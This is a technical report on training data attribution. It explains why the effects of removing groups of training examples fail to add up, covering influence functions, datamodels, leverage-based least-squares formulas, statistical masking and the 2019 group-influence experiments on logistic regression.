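# Non-additive effects of removing groups of training examples

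## What it means for removal effects to add up

Training data attribution is the branch of machine learning that traces a model's behaviour to the examples in its training set. Its basic experiment is to leave one example out, train the model again and record what changed. The experiment is older than modern neural networks, and Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, trace it to the statisticians Cook and Weisberg, who called it case deletion.

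Many practical questions concern groups of examples. *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (Koh, Ang and colleagues, 2019) mentions the data from one experimental batch, the data about one demographic group, and the share of credit due to one crowdworker. Retraining once for each possible group left out is infeasible, since thirty examples already have more than a billion subsets. The usual shortcut is to score each example in the group separately and add up the scores. The attribution paper *STRIDE* (2026) states this additivity as a formal assumption and finds it implicit in both gradient-based and representation-based methods.

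Even in simple cases, adding up the effects of removing individual examples can fail to predict the effect of removing them together. If a training set holds two copies of an example, deleting one may change almost nothing because the other remains, while deleting both may change a great deal.

### The training outcome as a function of the data

Let N be the set of training examples, numbered from 1 to n. For any subset S of N, let v(S) be the value of the target function after training on S alone. The target function is the number to be explained, such as the loss on a test example or the model's prediction for it. The numbered units can also be larger than single examples. Heidari, Arefin and colleagues (2026) number whole datasets in *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution*.

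Removing a set A has the group effect

G(A) = v(N∖A) − v(N),

which is the outcome after removal minus the outcome before it. When A has a single member i, this is the individual effect G(i). The non-additive part is the group effect minus the sum of the individual effects:

D(A) = G(A) − Σ G(i), summing over the members i of A.

Effects add up for a group A when D(A) is zero. A small effect from removing a group is not by itself evidence of interaction. If two examples have individual effects of +3 and −3, their effects are additive when removing both changes nothing.

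Papers differ on the sign of a removal effect. Koh and colleagues take the outcome after removal minus the outcome before, as do Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Most Influential Subset Selection*, and Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, and Saunshi, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Influence Functions and Datamodels via Harmonic Analysis*, subtract in the opposite order. Koh and colleagues remark in a footnote that statisticians usually mean the effect of adding weight to an example, which also reverses the sign. This report always uses after removal minus before, and flips the sign of results that follow the opposite convention. What the sign means still depends on the target function, because removing helpful examples has a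 positive effect on test loss but a negative effect on accuracy.

### Redundant and complementary examples

Suppose the target function is 1 when a model answers a particular question correctly and 0 otherwise, and only two training examples affect the answer. Consider two cases, one where either example is enough for a correct answer and one where both are required.

| | Needs either example | Needs both examples |
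|---|---|---|
| Outcome with both / one / neither | 1 / 1 / 0 | 1 / 0 / 0 |
| **Removal, starting with both** | | |
| Individual effect of each | 0 | −1 |
| Sum of individual effects | 0 | −2 |
| Group effect | −1 | −1 |
| Non-additive part | −1 | +1 |
| **Addition, starting with neither** | | |
| Effect of adding one | +1 | 0 |
| Sum of the two single additions | +2 | 0 |
| Effect of adding both | +1 | +1 |
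| Effect of both minus the sum | −1 | +1 |

Examples that can substitute for one another are redundant, and removing all of them has a larger effect than the sum of the effects of removing each one alone. Examples that help only in combination are complementary, and removing all of them has a smaller effect than that sum, because removing the first already eliminates the benefit. "Larger" and "smaller" refer to magnitude, since every sign in the table would flip if it showed loss instead of accuracy.

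For the redundant pair, the actual joint effect is 1 in both directions, but the sum of single effects is 0 for removal and 2 for addition. This difference explains many apparent contradictions between papers. Heo and colleagues write that additive scores overestimate the effect of adding two near-duplicates and underestimate the effect of removing a group of similar examples. Both statements are correct. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) also criticizes additive scores for over-counting near-duplicates, which applies to addition. For removal, Hu and colleagues prove the reverse in linear regression, where deleting all the copies of a point has a larger effect than the number of copies times the effect of deleting one.

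For a pair, the non-additive part of the effect is v(both) − v(first only) − v(second only) + v(neither), where v is the outcome, whether the pair is removed or added. Going from removal to addition reverses the sign of the main effects but not of this term, so a correction that enlarges one total shrinks the other.

Redundant pairs occur in ordinary data. *ProxySPEX* (2025) reports a search for interactions among the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. The redundant training images it found were similar to the test image being examined.

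Redundancy can also involve far more than two examples. Saunshi and colleagues consider a test point that a model gets right only when more than half of a set of related examples is present. With 101 such examples, removing any 50 has no effect, but removing 51 makes the answer wrong. They also show how much additivity depends on the target function. In a smoother version, the probability of the right answer follows an S-shaped curve in the share of related examples present, and effects on that probability do not add up. For the same training runs, effects on the log-odds (the logarithm of the probability of being right divided by the probability of being wrong) add up exactly, because the log-odds are a linear function of the share.

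### Influence functions, and the error they bring in

An influence function estimates a removal effect without any retraining. Training finds the parameters θ̂ that minimise the average loss over the n examples. Now put a small extra weight ε on the loss of example i. At ε = 0 nothing has changed, and at ε = −1/n the example has dropped out. For small ε the best parameters move by about −ε H⁻¹∇ℓ(zᵢ, θ̂), where ∇ℓ(zᵢ, θ̂) is the gradient of the loss on example i and H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss. Extending that movement all the way to ε = −1/n, and multiplying by the gradient of the target function f, gives the estimate

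Î(i) = (1/n) ∇f(θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(zᵢ, θ̂).

The derivation needs a twice-differentiable loss and an invertible Hessian. It also makes two linear approximations, one for how the parameters respond to the weight and one for how the target function responds to the parameters. For a group, every member gets the same ε, so the gradients add and Î(A) is the sum of the members' Î(i). The estimate is therefore additive even if the model's true effects are not, and Heo and colleagues call this additivity "a consequence of the first-order approximation". Koh and colleagues note that the estimate is not additive when the target function is the loss on the removed examples themselves, because the function then changes with the choice of group.

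There are now three quantities in play: the true group effect, the sum of the true individual effects, and the sum of the estimated influences. The distance from first to last splits in two:

G(A) − Î(A) = [G(A) − Σ G(i)] + [Σ G(i) − Σ Î(i)].

The first bracket is the non-additive part, and the second is estimation error, which exists even for a group of one. The two can reinforce or cancel each other, so you can't tell how far the true effects are from adding up just by comparing G(A) with Î(A).

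Papers often fail to distinguish non-additivity from errors in the individual estimates. Koh and colleagues compared the true effects of removing groups with the sums of influence estimates for their members, and found that the sums were usually too small. Hammoudeh and Lowd cite that work for the claim that the true influence of a coherent group often exceeds the sum of its members' true influences. The claim may well hold for groups of similar examples, but the measurements don't establish it, because each individual estimate could have been too small. In linear regression each one is, by a factor that depends on the example's leverage (how strongly it determines its own fitted value). The claim also fails for complementary examples, as the table shows. Hu and colleagues separate the two sources of error by using linear regression, where exact individual effects are easy to compute. They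 select the examples with the largest effects and show that this selection can still miss the most influential set. Because the individual effects are exact, the failure must come from non-additivity.

### Linear datamodels

*Datamodels* (Ilyas, Park and colleagues, 2022) obtains additive scores in another way, by fitting a function to the results of many real retrainings on random subsets. This function, called a datamodel, predicts the training outcome from the list of included examples. The linear version is w₀ + Σ wᵢ, summed over the included examples. Each weight is the predicted effect of including an example, so the predicted effect of removing A is minus the sum of its members' weights. The weights are averages over many random subsets and can differ a good deal from individual effects. Suppose the outcome is 1 if at least one of two examples is included and 0 otherwise, and each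 example enters a subset independently with probability 1/2. The best-fitting weight is 1/2 for each, since an example changes the outcome only in the half of the subsets that lack its partner. The datamodel then predicts an effect of −1/2 for removing one example, although the true effect is 0, and correctly predicts −1 for removing both. If the inclusion probability rises to 0.9, the weights fall to 0.1 and the predicted group effect shrinks to −0.2.

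### The exact expansion

A linear function leaves out everything that depends on combinations, but adding enough terms recovers the outcome exactly. Write zᵢ = 1 if unit i is in the training subset and zᵢ = 0 if it is not. Then

v = c₀ + Σ cᵢzᵢ + Σ cᵢⱼzᵢzⱼ + Σ cᵢⱼₖzᵢzⱼzₖ + …,

with one term for each single unit, each pair, each triple and so on up to the full set. Heidari and colleagues prove that every function on subsets has exactly one such expansion. The coefficient of a set B comes from the outcomes on its own subsets, with alternating signs:

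c_B = Σ (−1)^(|B|−|C|) v(C), summing over all subsets C of B.

For the toy cases, this gives z₁ + z₂ − z₁z₂ when either example is enough for the model, and z₁z₂ when it needs both. The interaction degree is the largest number of units that appear together in a term with a nonzero coefficient. It is 2 in both cases, but a linear datamodel can represent only functions of degree 0 or 1.

The expansion shows where the non-additive part comes from. Removing A wipes out every term that contains at least one member of A. Summing the individual effects subtracts the same term once for every member it contains. A term containing three members of A therefore goes once in the group effect and three times in the sum, and in general

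D(A) = Σ (|A∩B| − 1) c_B, summing over all sets B that share at least two members with A.

These sets B may also contain units outside A, so the data that stay in training affect how the removed examples interact. For example, suppose there are three interchangeable sources, any one of which is enough. Their expansion is z₁ + z₂ + z₃ − z₁z₂ − z₁z₃ − z₂z₃ + z₁z₂z₃. Removing any one or two of them has no effect, so every pair looks additive, because the pair term and the triple term cancel. Removing all three lowers the output from 1 to 0. Someone who tested only pairs against the full training set would wrongly conclude that the sources don't interact.

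An exact description of n units requires 2ⁿ coefficients. For 24 units, that is more than 16 million, each a combination of training outcomes.

### Noise in a measured interaction

For neural networks, estimating even a single v(S) takes more than one training run. Training starts from random weights and draws the data in random order, so the same dataset can yield different models, as Mlodozeniec and colleagues stress. v(S) is therefore best defined as the average outcome over runs, and one run gives that average plus noise with standard deviation σ. Saunshi and colleagues suggest 10 to 50 runs per subset.

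Noise from the random seed can be large. In *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026) trained models on random halves of a dataset and measured the ratio of the variance due to the seed to the variance due to the choice of half. The median ratio over test examples was 0.19 for BERT, a language model, on a question-answering task, and 0.39 for the small version of GPT-2 on Wikipedia text. For an image classifier on CIFAR-10 it was 3.43, meaning that a new seed changed the classifier's output more than a new random half of the training data did. A single example normally matters far less than the choice of half, and *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024) warns that retraining noise often drowns out its effect.

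Interactions are harder still to measure. The non-additive part for a pair is

D({i, j}) = v(N∖{i, j}) − v(N∖{i}) − v(N∖{j}) + v(N).

If each of the four outcomes is averaged over T independent runs, each average has variance σ²/T. The interaction therefore has variance 4σ²/T and standard error 2σ/√T. For an interaction of size σ/10 to be two standard errors from zero, each outcome requires 1,600 runs, or 6,400 in total for one pair. Estimating an individual effect of the same size with the same precision requires 1,600 runs in total.

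Larger groups make the estimate noisier, because v(N) enters the calculation k − 1 times for a group of k. The variance becomes (σ²/T)(1 + k + (k − 1)²), so for ten examples the standard error is about 9.6σ/√T. Most of this error comes from the full-data outcome, so extra runs on the full dataset are the most efficient way to reduce it. The group effect alone is much easier to measure precisely, and *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) describes group removals as more stable to measure. This is probably one reason neural network researchers so often compare true group effects with estimated individual ones.

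Sharing seeds can reduce the number of runs needed. *LoRIF* (2026) used 50 seeds in one experiment. Each seed was used to train one model on all 1,024 text sequences and 50 models that each lacked one sequence, for a total of 2,550 runs. Runs with the same seed had the same initial weights and data order. If the noise in such runs has correlation ρ, the standard error of a pairwise interaction falls to 2σ√((1 − ρ)/T). The size of the reduction depends on how similar the runs remain during training. Vary and colleagues, who shared seeds in their GPT-2 experiment, point out that a seed's effect can include a part that varies with the subset, and that only the part common to all subsets cancels.

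## Least-squares regression, where the group effect has an exact formula

In linear regression, the effect of any removal has an exact formula, so we can compare the group effect, the individual effects and the influence estimates directly, without retraining or noise from random seeds. Each training example is a list xᵢ of d features and a number yᵢ, and training finds the d coefficients θ̂ that minimise the sum of squared errors. The target function is the prediction x₀ᵀθ̂ for some test input x₀.

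### Leverage and cross-leverage

The leverage hᵢ of a training point is the amount the fit at that point rises when its value yᵢ increases by 1 and all the other data stay the same. It lies between 0 and 1. The model's prediction at the point depends almost entirely on the other data when hᵢ is near 0, but as hᵢ approaches 1, the model passes almost exactly through the point, whatever the value of yᵢ.

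The fit would move at other points too. The movement at point j is the cross-leverage hᵢⱼ, which is positive for two points with similar features and often negative for two points at opposite ends of a fitted line, because raising one end of the line lowers the other.

Let K be the sum of xᵢxᵢᵀ over the training set. Then hᵢ = xᵢᵀK⁻¹xᵢ and hᵢⱼ = xᵢᵀK⁻¹xⱼ, so both depend only on the features. *Linear Regression Diagnostics* (Welsch and Kuh, 1977), an early collection of methods for finding data points that distort a regression, notes that the leverages sum to the number of coefficients, d, so the average leverage is d/n. It also uses the identity that the squares of a point's cross-leverages with all other points sum to hᵢ(1 − hᵢ). When yᵢ rises by 1, the test prediction also changes, by tᵢ = x₀ᵀK⁻¹xᵢ.

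### Deleting one point, then a set

Let rᵢ be the fitted value minus yᵢ. At the least-squares solution, the sum of xᵢrᵢ over all training points is zero. Deleting a set A leaves a sum of −Σ xᵢrᵢ over the members of A, and the coefficients have to move until the sum over the remaining points is zero again. Moving them by Δ changes that sum by (K − K_A)Δ, where K_A is the part of K that came from A. Hence

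Δ = (K − K_A)⁻¹ Σ xᵢrᵢ, summing over the members of A.

*Testing Most Influential Sets* (2025) contains this form of the result, with an optional penalty on large coefficients. The result is easiest to understand with a single feature and no intercept. For that case, Konrad and Kuschnig (2026), in *Finding Most Influential Sets*, write the group effect as a ratio. The numerator is the sum of xᵢrᵢ over the deleted points, so it is additive. The denominator is the sum of xᵢ² over the remaining points. It shrinks with every deletion, so each deleted point has a larger effect when others are deleted too.

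For one point the matrix inverse simplifies. Multiplying out gives (K − xᵢxᵢᵀ)K⁻¹xᵢ = (1 − hᵢ)xᵢ, so (K − xᵢxᵢᵀ)⁻¹xᵢ = K⁻¹xᵢ/(1 − hᵢ), and the individual effect is

G(i) = tᵢrᵢ / (1 − hᵢ).

The influence estimate is Î(i) = tᵢrᵢ, because it leaves K unchanged when point i is removed. The true effect is 1.11 times the estimate at a leverage of 0.1 and 10 times at a leverage of 0.9.

The same step works for a set of k points. Stack their features as the rows of a matrix X_A, their residuals in a list r_A and their tᵢ in a list t_A. Let M_A be the k × k matrix with the members' leverages on the diagonal and their cross-leverages everywhere else. Then (K − K_A)K⁻¹X_Aᵀ = X_Aᵀ(I − M_A), which leads to the closed form that Hu and colleagues state as their Proposition 3.2:

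G(A) = t_Aᵀ (I − M_A)⁻¹ r_A.

The product (I − M_A)⁻¹r_A lists the errors that a model trained without A would make on the members of A. The group effect is therefore the sum of tᵢ times the error on i when the whole group is absent. The individual effect of i uses the error when only i is absent, and the influence estimate uses the error when nothing is removed. The gap between the group effect and the sum of the individual effects therefore depends on how much removing the other members changes the model's error on each i.

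### The inverse as a series

As long as the remaining data still determine every coefficient, the inverse equals a convergent series, I + M_A + M_A² + …, and the group effect becomes

G(A) = Σ tᵢrᵢ + Σ tᵢhᵢⱼrⱼ + Σ tᵢhᵢⱼhⱼₗrₗ + …,

where every index runs over all members of A, repeats are allowed, and hᵢᵢ means the leverage hᵢ. The first sum is the influence estimate for the group.

Each later term follows a chain from one member to another. The chains that never leave point i add up to tᵢrᵢ(1 + hᵢ + hᵢ² + …), which is exactly the individual effect. The chains that visit at least two different members add up to the non-additive part. The influence estimate's two errors therefore have different sources, since leverage alone produces the error in the individual estimates, while the non-additive part requires cross-leverage.

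Hu and colleagues prove that keeping the first m terms is the same as taking an m-th order Taylor expansion in the weight on the removed group. Second-order estimators, covered in a later section, keep the first two terms. For a group of k examples, the second term contains k(k − 1) cross products. When most of these have the same sign, interactions grow much faster than the group size.

### Amplification and cancellation in a pair

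For two points the formula is short enough to write out:

G({i, j}) = [(1 − hᵢ)(1 − hⱼ)(G(i) + G(j)) + hᵢⱼ(tᵢrⱼ + tⱼrᵢ)] / [(1 − hᵢ)(1 − hⱼ) − hᵢⱼ²].

If hᵢⱼ is zero, this reduces to G(i) + G(j). Hu and colleagues name two ways in which it can depart from the sum.

Amplification means the group effect is well above the sum of the individual effects. They trace it to hᵢⱼ² in the denominator, which inflates the total whatever the sign of the cross-leverage. Welsch and Kuh had already written this denominator as (1 − hᵢ)(1 − hⱼ)(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between the two residuals, and suggested searching the residual correlations for clues to influential groups.

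For close duplicates, however, most of the gap between the group effect and the sum of the individual effects comes from the numerator. Take two copies of a point with leverage 0.1 and tᵢrᵢ = 1. The individual effects sum to 2.22, and the group effect is 2.5. The smaller denominator alone would raise the total only to 2.25. The remaining 0.25 comes from the cross terms tᵢrⱼ and tⱼrᵢ in the numerator, which are positive because the two points have the same features and the same error.

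The cross terms can also be negative, which may lead to cancellation, where removing a second point undoes part of the effect of removing the first. For example, suppose a line with an intercept is fitted to 20 points, and the test input is the average of their inputs. One point lies far to the left and another equally far to the right. Each has leverage 0.2, and their cross-leverage is −0.1. The left point is 4 units below the line and the right point is 0.2 below it.

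Removing the left point alone raises the test prediction by 0.25, and removing the right point alone raises it by 0.0125. Removing both raises it by 0.233, less than removing the left point alone does. Removing the left point tilts the line up on the left and down on the right. The right point, which was just below the line, is then 0.3 above it, so removing it as well lowers the prediction.

With a single feature and no intercept, this can't happen to two points whose individual effects have the same sign. Removing the second point increases the numerator of Konrad and Kuschnig's ratio and decreases the denominator, so the effect can only grow.

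### Five identical copies

When we remove all c copies of a point from a training set, every entry of M_A is the same number h. The group effect is then c·tr/(1 − ch), while the individual effects sum to c·tr/(1 − h). Hu and colleagues give the ratio of the group effect to one copy's individual effect as c(1 − h)/(1 − ch).

The mean of ten numbers is a least-squares regression with only an intercept, in which every number has leverage 0.1. If five of the numbers are 1 and five are 0, the mean is 0.5. Deleting one of the 1s lowers the mean to 4/9, a drop of 0.056, so the five individual effects add up to 0.278. Deleting all five 1s lowers the mean to 0, a drop of 0.5. The influence estimate is a drop of 0.05 for each 1, or 0.25 for the group, which is 0.25 less than the true group effect. Of that shortfall, 0.028 is error in the individual estimates and 0.222 is non-additive.

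The table keeps c at 5 and raises the leverage, in the same units.

| Leverage h of one copy | ch | Influence sum | Sum of individual effects | Group effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.1 | 5 | 5.10 | 5.56 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 5 | 5.56 | 10 |
| 0.19 | 0.95 | 5 | 6.17 | 100 |
| 0.199 | 0.995 | 5 | 6.24 | 1,000 |

The individual effects hardly change down the table, because four copies always remain to constrain the fit. The group effect grows without limit relative to the individual effects. With one feature and no intercept, ch is the copies' share of the total Σxᵢ², and 1 − ch is the share from other data. More generally, 1 − ch measures how much the rest of the training set constrains the prediction at the copies' location. When ch reaches 1, the copies are the only training examples with a nonzero component in some direction of feature space. Removing them leaves infinitely many coefficient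 vectors that fit the remaining data equally well, so the group effect has no definite value. Welsch and Kuh describe the same situation for a single point with leverage 1, where one parameter is in effect "dedicated to one data point".

A group effect of 1,000 influence estimates need not be a large change in the prediction. The residual r is 1 − ch times the error that the model would make without the copies. At ch = 0.995, the copies' residual is 1/200 of that error, so their influence estimates are small too. A penalty on large coefficients, as in ridge regression, keeps the group effect finite. It adds a constant to the diagonal of K, which lowers every leverage and guarantees a unique solution even when no data remain in some direction.

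### When the effects add up

For a linear target function, the effects within a group add exactly if all the cross-leverages between its members are zero. They can also add by coincidence, when the terms of the series offset each other for a particular test input. If a regression predicts each category's average, points in different categories have zero cross-leverage, so the effect of removing one point from each category is exactly the sum of the individual effects. Points in the same category behave like the numbers in the averaging example.

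In an ordinary regression, the cross-leverages are not all zero, because the squares of a point's cross-leverages sum to hᵢ(1 − hᵢ), which is zero only when the leverage hᵢ is 0 or 1. A nonlinear target function can also make effects non-additive. If two removals shift a test prediction by u and v, and these shifts add exactly, the squared error on that test point still has a non-additive part of 2uv.

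Cross-leverages can still be small enough for sums of single-point effects to approximate the group effect well. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, add up single-point estimates that include the factor 1/(1 − h) and leave out all interactions. They bound the difference between this sum and a Newton step, which updates the parameters using the curvature of the remaining data. For least squares the Newton step is exact, so their result bounds the non-additive part. The bound grows with the square of the group size and with the size of the largest cross-leverages.

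They also tested the sum on logistic regression, which predicts one of two classes, using image, text and audio data. They removed between 0.1% and 5% of the training examples, either at random or in clusters of similar examples. The corrected sums closely matched the true effects in nearly every case, while plain influence sums were usually too small. So in those models, most of the error in the influence sums came from the individual estimates, and very little came from interactions between the removed examples.

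The size of the data helps explain this. Their audio set has 1,600 clips with 512 features each. In a least-squares regression of that size, the average leverage is 0.32, which makes the effect of removing one point about 1.5 times its influence estimate. The squares of a typical point's cross-leverages sum to about 0.22, but this is spread over 1,599 other points, so a typical cross-leverage is about 0.012 in magnitude. Cross-leverages of mixed sign also tend to offset each other.

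### Masking

Statisticians encountered the same failure decades earlier while looking for outliers, and they call it masking. Roberts, Zheng and Martin's *An adaptive, automatic multiple-case deletion technique for detecting influence in regression* describes a masked point as one whose influence appears only after one or more other points are deleted. Diagnostics that delete one point at a time can miss such points.

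Welsch and Kuh examined a regression of national savings rates on income, income growth and age structure in 50 countries. Libya had far above average leverage and a strong effect on the coefficients, so they deleted it and reran the diagnostics. Jamaica, which had not stood out before, then had the largest overall effect on the coefficients. The two countries had the highest income growth in the data, and the squared correlation between their residuals was 0.173, the highest of any pair.

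Huang, Burt and colleagues (2024), in *Approximations to worst-case data dropping*, prove that masking can be severe with only two points. They fit a line through the origin and move two neighbouring points out together along a line of slope 1. The fitted slope approaches 1, and deleting either point barely changes it because the other keeps it near 1. The sum of the two individual effects therefore tends to zero. Deleting both points returns the slope to the one fitted to the remaining data, which can be any value.

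Their simulated example, which is less extreme, has 1,000 points scattered around a line of slope −1 and 10 more in a distant cluster. Removing the cluster changes the fitted slope from 0.52 to −0.99. Each clustered point has a leverage of about 0.096, so ch is about 0.96, and the formula for copies, which nearly applies here, gives a group effect more than twenty times the sum of the individual effects. The ten exact single-deletion effects add up to a fall in the slope of less than 0.1, while the true fall is 1.51.

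Huang and colleagues also review earlier attempts to handle masking. In 1984 Gray and Ling used cross-leverages to look for influential groups, and in 1995 Lawrance showed that masking between two points depends on their residuals, leverages and cross-leverage, the same quantities as in the pair formula. A simpler method was to delete the worst point, refit and repeat, as in the Libya example. Welsch and Kuh warned in 1977 that this does not fully solve the problem, and later work on searching for influential sets has confirmed this.

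## The 2019 test of influence functions on groups removed from logistic regression

Classification models have no exact formula for the effect of removing a group, so finding the true effect requires retraining. Earlier tests of influence estimates had mostly covered single examples. In 2019 Koh and colleagues retrained such models more than 8,000 times to see how well sums of these estimates predict the effects of removing large groups. They expected these effects to be much harder to predict, because members of a large group can be redundant.

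All the models were logistic regressions, which turn a weighted sum of features into the probability of a class. The loss is convex and includes a penalty (λ/2)‖θ‖² on large weights, so each training set has a single best set of weights and the random seed doesn't affect the result.

### Datasets, groups and target functions

The main test used five datasets.

| Dataset | Task | Training examples | Features | Test accuracy |
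|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | Will a patient return to hospital? | 20,000 | 127 | 68.2% |
| Enron | Is an email spam? | 4,137 | 3,289 | 96.1% |
| Dogfish | Does a photo show a dog or a fish? | 1,800 | 2,048 | 98.5% |
| MNIST | Which handwritten digit is this? | 55,000 | 784 | 92.1% |
| CDR | Does a text report that a chemical causes a disease? | 24,177 | 328 | 67.4% |

Koh and colleagues wanted to make the influence estimates as inaccurate as possible, so they looked for groups whose members would act together. They built groups in seven ways:

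- examples with similar values of one randomly chosen feature
- examples from a cluster in feature space
- examples from a cluster of similar loss gradients
- random examples from one class
- random examples from the whole dataset
- examples with large positive influence on the loss at a test point
- examples with large negative influence on that loss

Each of the first five methods produced 100 groups per dataset, with sizes spread evenly from 0.25% to 25% of the training data. Each of the last two produced 100 groups for each of six test points, three chosen at random and three with the highest loss. The total was 1,700 groups per dataset, except for MNIST, which had slightly fewer because each digit accounts for only about 10% of the data and larger single-class groups were impossible.

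The study used three target functions. The first was the test prediction, which is the weighted sum θᵀx for a test input before it is converted to a probability. The second was the loss on a test point. The third was the self-loss, which is the total loss on the removed examples themselves. Self-loss matters for cross-validation, which involves training a model without some examples and then measuring its error on them.

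### Accurate rankings and inaccurate sizes

Influence functions ranked the groups well by effect. The Spearman correlation between predicted and true effects, which equals 1 when the two rankings are identical, ranged from 0.89 to 0.99 across the datasets and target functions.

The predicted sizes were much less accurate. Absolute and relative errors were often large, and the predictions usually had the right sign but were too small. The only exception was groups whose removal was predicted to lower the test loss. Influence extends a straight line from the current weights, and a convex loss curves upward away from that line, so the prediction understates increases in the loss and can overstate decreases.

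One can easily remove part of this error by using influence to estimate the new weights and then computing the test loss at those weights, instead of extrapolating the target function linearly. Koh and colleagues found that this reduced the error for test loss, but only slightly for self-loss. Stronger penalties also improved the correlation.

### The one-step Newton approximation

To explain these results, Koh and colleagues turned to a more accurate estimate that the statistician Daryl Pregibon had studied for logistic regression in 1981. Let H be the Hessian of the total training loss, including the penalty, and let H_A be the part that comes from the removed group A. Let g_A be the sum of the group's gradients. The two methods estimate the change in the weights as

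influence: H⁻¹ g_A

one Newton step: (H − H_A)⁻¹ g_A.

The influence estimate and the Newton step start from the same gradients. The influence estimate uses the curvature of the full training loss, including the removed group, while the Newton step uses only the curvature of the remaining loss. If the removed group supplies a share s of the curvature in some direction, the Newton step moves 1/(1 − s) times as far in that direction as the influence estimate does. That is twice as far when s is 0.5 and ten times as far when s is 0.9.

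For least squares, the Newton step gives the exact group effect on a prediction, because the curvature doesn't depend on the weights. In logistic regression it does. An example to which the model gives probability p contributes curvature p(1 − p)xxᵀ, which shrinks as the model becomes more certain. The Newton step keeps every p at its old value. It therefore amounts to the exact removal formula for a regression in which example i has weight pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) and leverage

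hᵢ = pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) xᵢᵀ H⁻¹ xᵢ.

The Newton step can therefore capture interactions. Like the least-squares formula, it includes the cross-leverages between removed examples, so its estimate for a group is not the sum of its estimates for the members. It requires a new matrix inverse for every group, whereas influence functions reuse one inverse for all groups.

On Enron, Dogfish and CDR, the Newton step closely matched the true effects, even where the influence estimates were far off. It was less accurate on Diabetes. Koh and colleagues left out MNIST because the calculation required too much computation.

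### Splitting the error in two

The Newton step lets them write the error of influence as a sum:

true effect − influence = (true effect − Newton) + (Newton − influence).

The first bracket comes from the change in curvature as the weights move. Koh and colleagues bound its size by

n k² C_f C_H C_ℓ² / (σ_min + λ)³,

where k is the number of removed examples and σ_min is the smallest eigenvalue of the Hessian without the penalty. The constants C_f and C_H limit how quickly the target function and an example's Hessian can change as the weights move, and C_ℓ is the length of the largest gradient of any training example. For a quadratic loss C_H is zero, and so is the error.

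The second bracket comes from the curvature that leaves with the group, plus any curvature of the target function. For a linear target function it depends on the matrix

D = (I − H^(−1/2) H_A H^(−1/2))⁻¹ − I,

which stretches a direction by s/(1 − s) when the group supplies a share s of its curvature. The penalty always stays behind, so s can never reach 1. If σ_max is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian without the penalty, no direction is stretched by more than σ_max/λ.

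The second bracket contains some non-additivity and some error in the individual estimates, because H_A changes the effect of each example alone as well as the interactions between examples. Koh and colleagues didn't measure true individual effects, so their results can't separate the two.

### Bounds for self-loss and for copies

In two special cases, influence must underestimate the Newton step. The first is self-loss. Here the gradient of the target function is g_A itself, so the influence estimate is g_Aᵀ H⁻¹ g_A, which can't be negative. Removing curvature can only make this quantity larger. Apart from a term for the third derivative of the loss, the Newton estimate lies between the influence estimate and

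1 + 3σ_max/(2λ) + σ_max²/(2λ²)

times that estimate. This explains why earlier researchers had found that influence underestimates the error in cross-validation.

The second case is the effect of removing c copies of one example on a test prediction. The Newton estimate of this effect is the influence sum divided by 1 − ch, as in the least-squares formula for copies, except that h is now the weighted leverage. This estimate is at most 1 + σ_max/λ times the influence sum.

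Koh and colleagues call such a limit a cone constraint, because on a plot of predicted against true effects the points must fall between two lines through the origin. A narrow cone would guarantee a good correlation, but the penalties in the experiments were small compared with σ_max, which made the cones wide. If σ_max is 100 times λ, the Newton estimate can be up to 101 times the influence sum for copies and 5,151 times for self-loss. The measured points lay close to a single curve inside the cones, and the theory didn't explain why.

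The bound on the Newton error has a similar weakness. *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025) points out that the penalty λ that gives the best test loss shrinks roughly in proportion to d/n, where d is the number of features and n is the number of training examples. Bounds with λ³ in the denominator then grow with the dataset, even if the group and the number of features stay the same. Such a bound can't explain why the Newton step is more accurate than influence.

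### Two counterexamples

Koh and colleagues also built datasets in which the correlation breaks down. Both compare influence with the Newton step instead of with retrained models.

In the first, the removed curvature changes the direction in which the weights move. If influence and the Newton step predict changes in different directions, some test input is at right angles to the change predicted by influence but not to the one predicted by the Newton step. Influence then predicts no effect on that input, while the Newton step predicts a large one. For another input, the two predictions have opposite signs.

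To produce this, they drew 120 training points with 60 features from two overlapping bell-shaped distributions, one for each class. They selected the 120 pairs of points for which the two predicted changes differed most in direction, then solved for a test input that made the two sets of predictions nearly uncorrelated. Some pairs had effects of opposite sign. This shows that failure is possible, but not that it is common, because they chose both the groups and the test input to cause it.

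The second counterexample uses a training set with two features, made up of many copies of four distinct points, two on each axis. Because the axes are at right angles, the points' distance from the origin sets the factor 1/(1 − ch) separately on each axis. Influence always underestimates the Newton effect here, but by a small factor on one axis and a large factor on the other. A plot of influence against the Newton effect therefore shows two separate lines, and influence can rank groups in the wrong order. For example, a group with an influence sum of 5 and ch = 0.9 has a Newton effect of 50, while a group with an influence sum of 8 and ch = 0.2 has a Newton effect of 10.

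### Labelling functions and crowdworkers

Real datasets often come in groups that nobody built for an experiment. Koh and colleagues studied two kinds.

The labels in CDR come from 28 labelling functions, small programs that either label an example or abstain. Researchers had produced them by converting people's written explanations into code. When k functions labelled the same text, Koh and colleagues made k copies of it with weight 1/k each, so that removing one function removed only its share of the text's weight. The Spearman correlation between the predicted and true effects of removal on the total test loss was 1.

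Labelling functions had more influence when they labelled more examples, but not when their labels were more accurate. This is partly because each function can give only one of the two labels, so removing one that labels many examples shifts the balance between the classes. That shift helps the model on one class and hurts it on the other. The two effects partly cancel, so a single figure for the whole test set would hide much of the change.

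The second dataset was MultiNLI, in which a model decides whether two sentences agree, contradict each other or do neither. It has 392,702 training examples, written by 380 crowdworkers. Koh and colleagues removed each worker's examples in turn and found correlations of 0.77 to 0.86 between the predicted and actual effects, depending on the genre of the test text. The model averaged the word vectors in each sentence and was only 50.4% accurate, where guessing would give about 33%.

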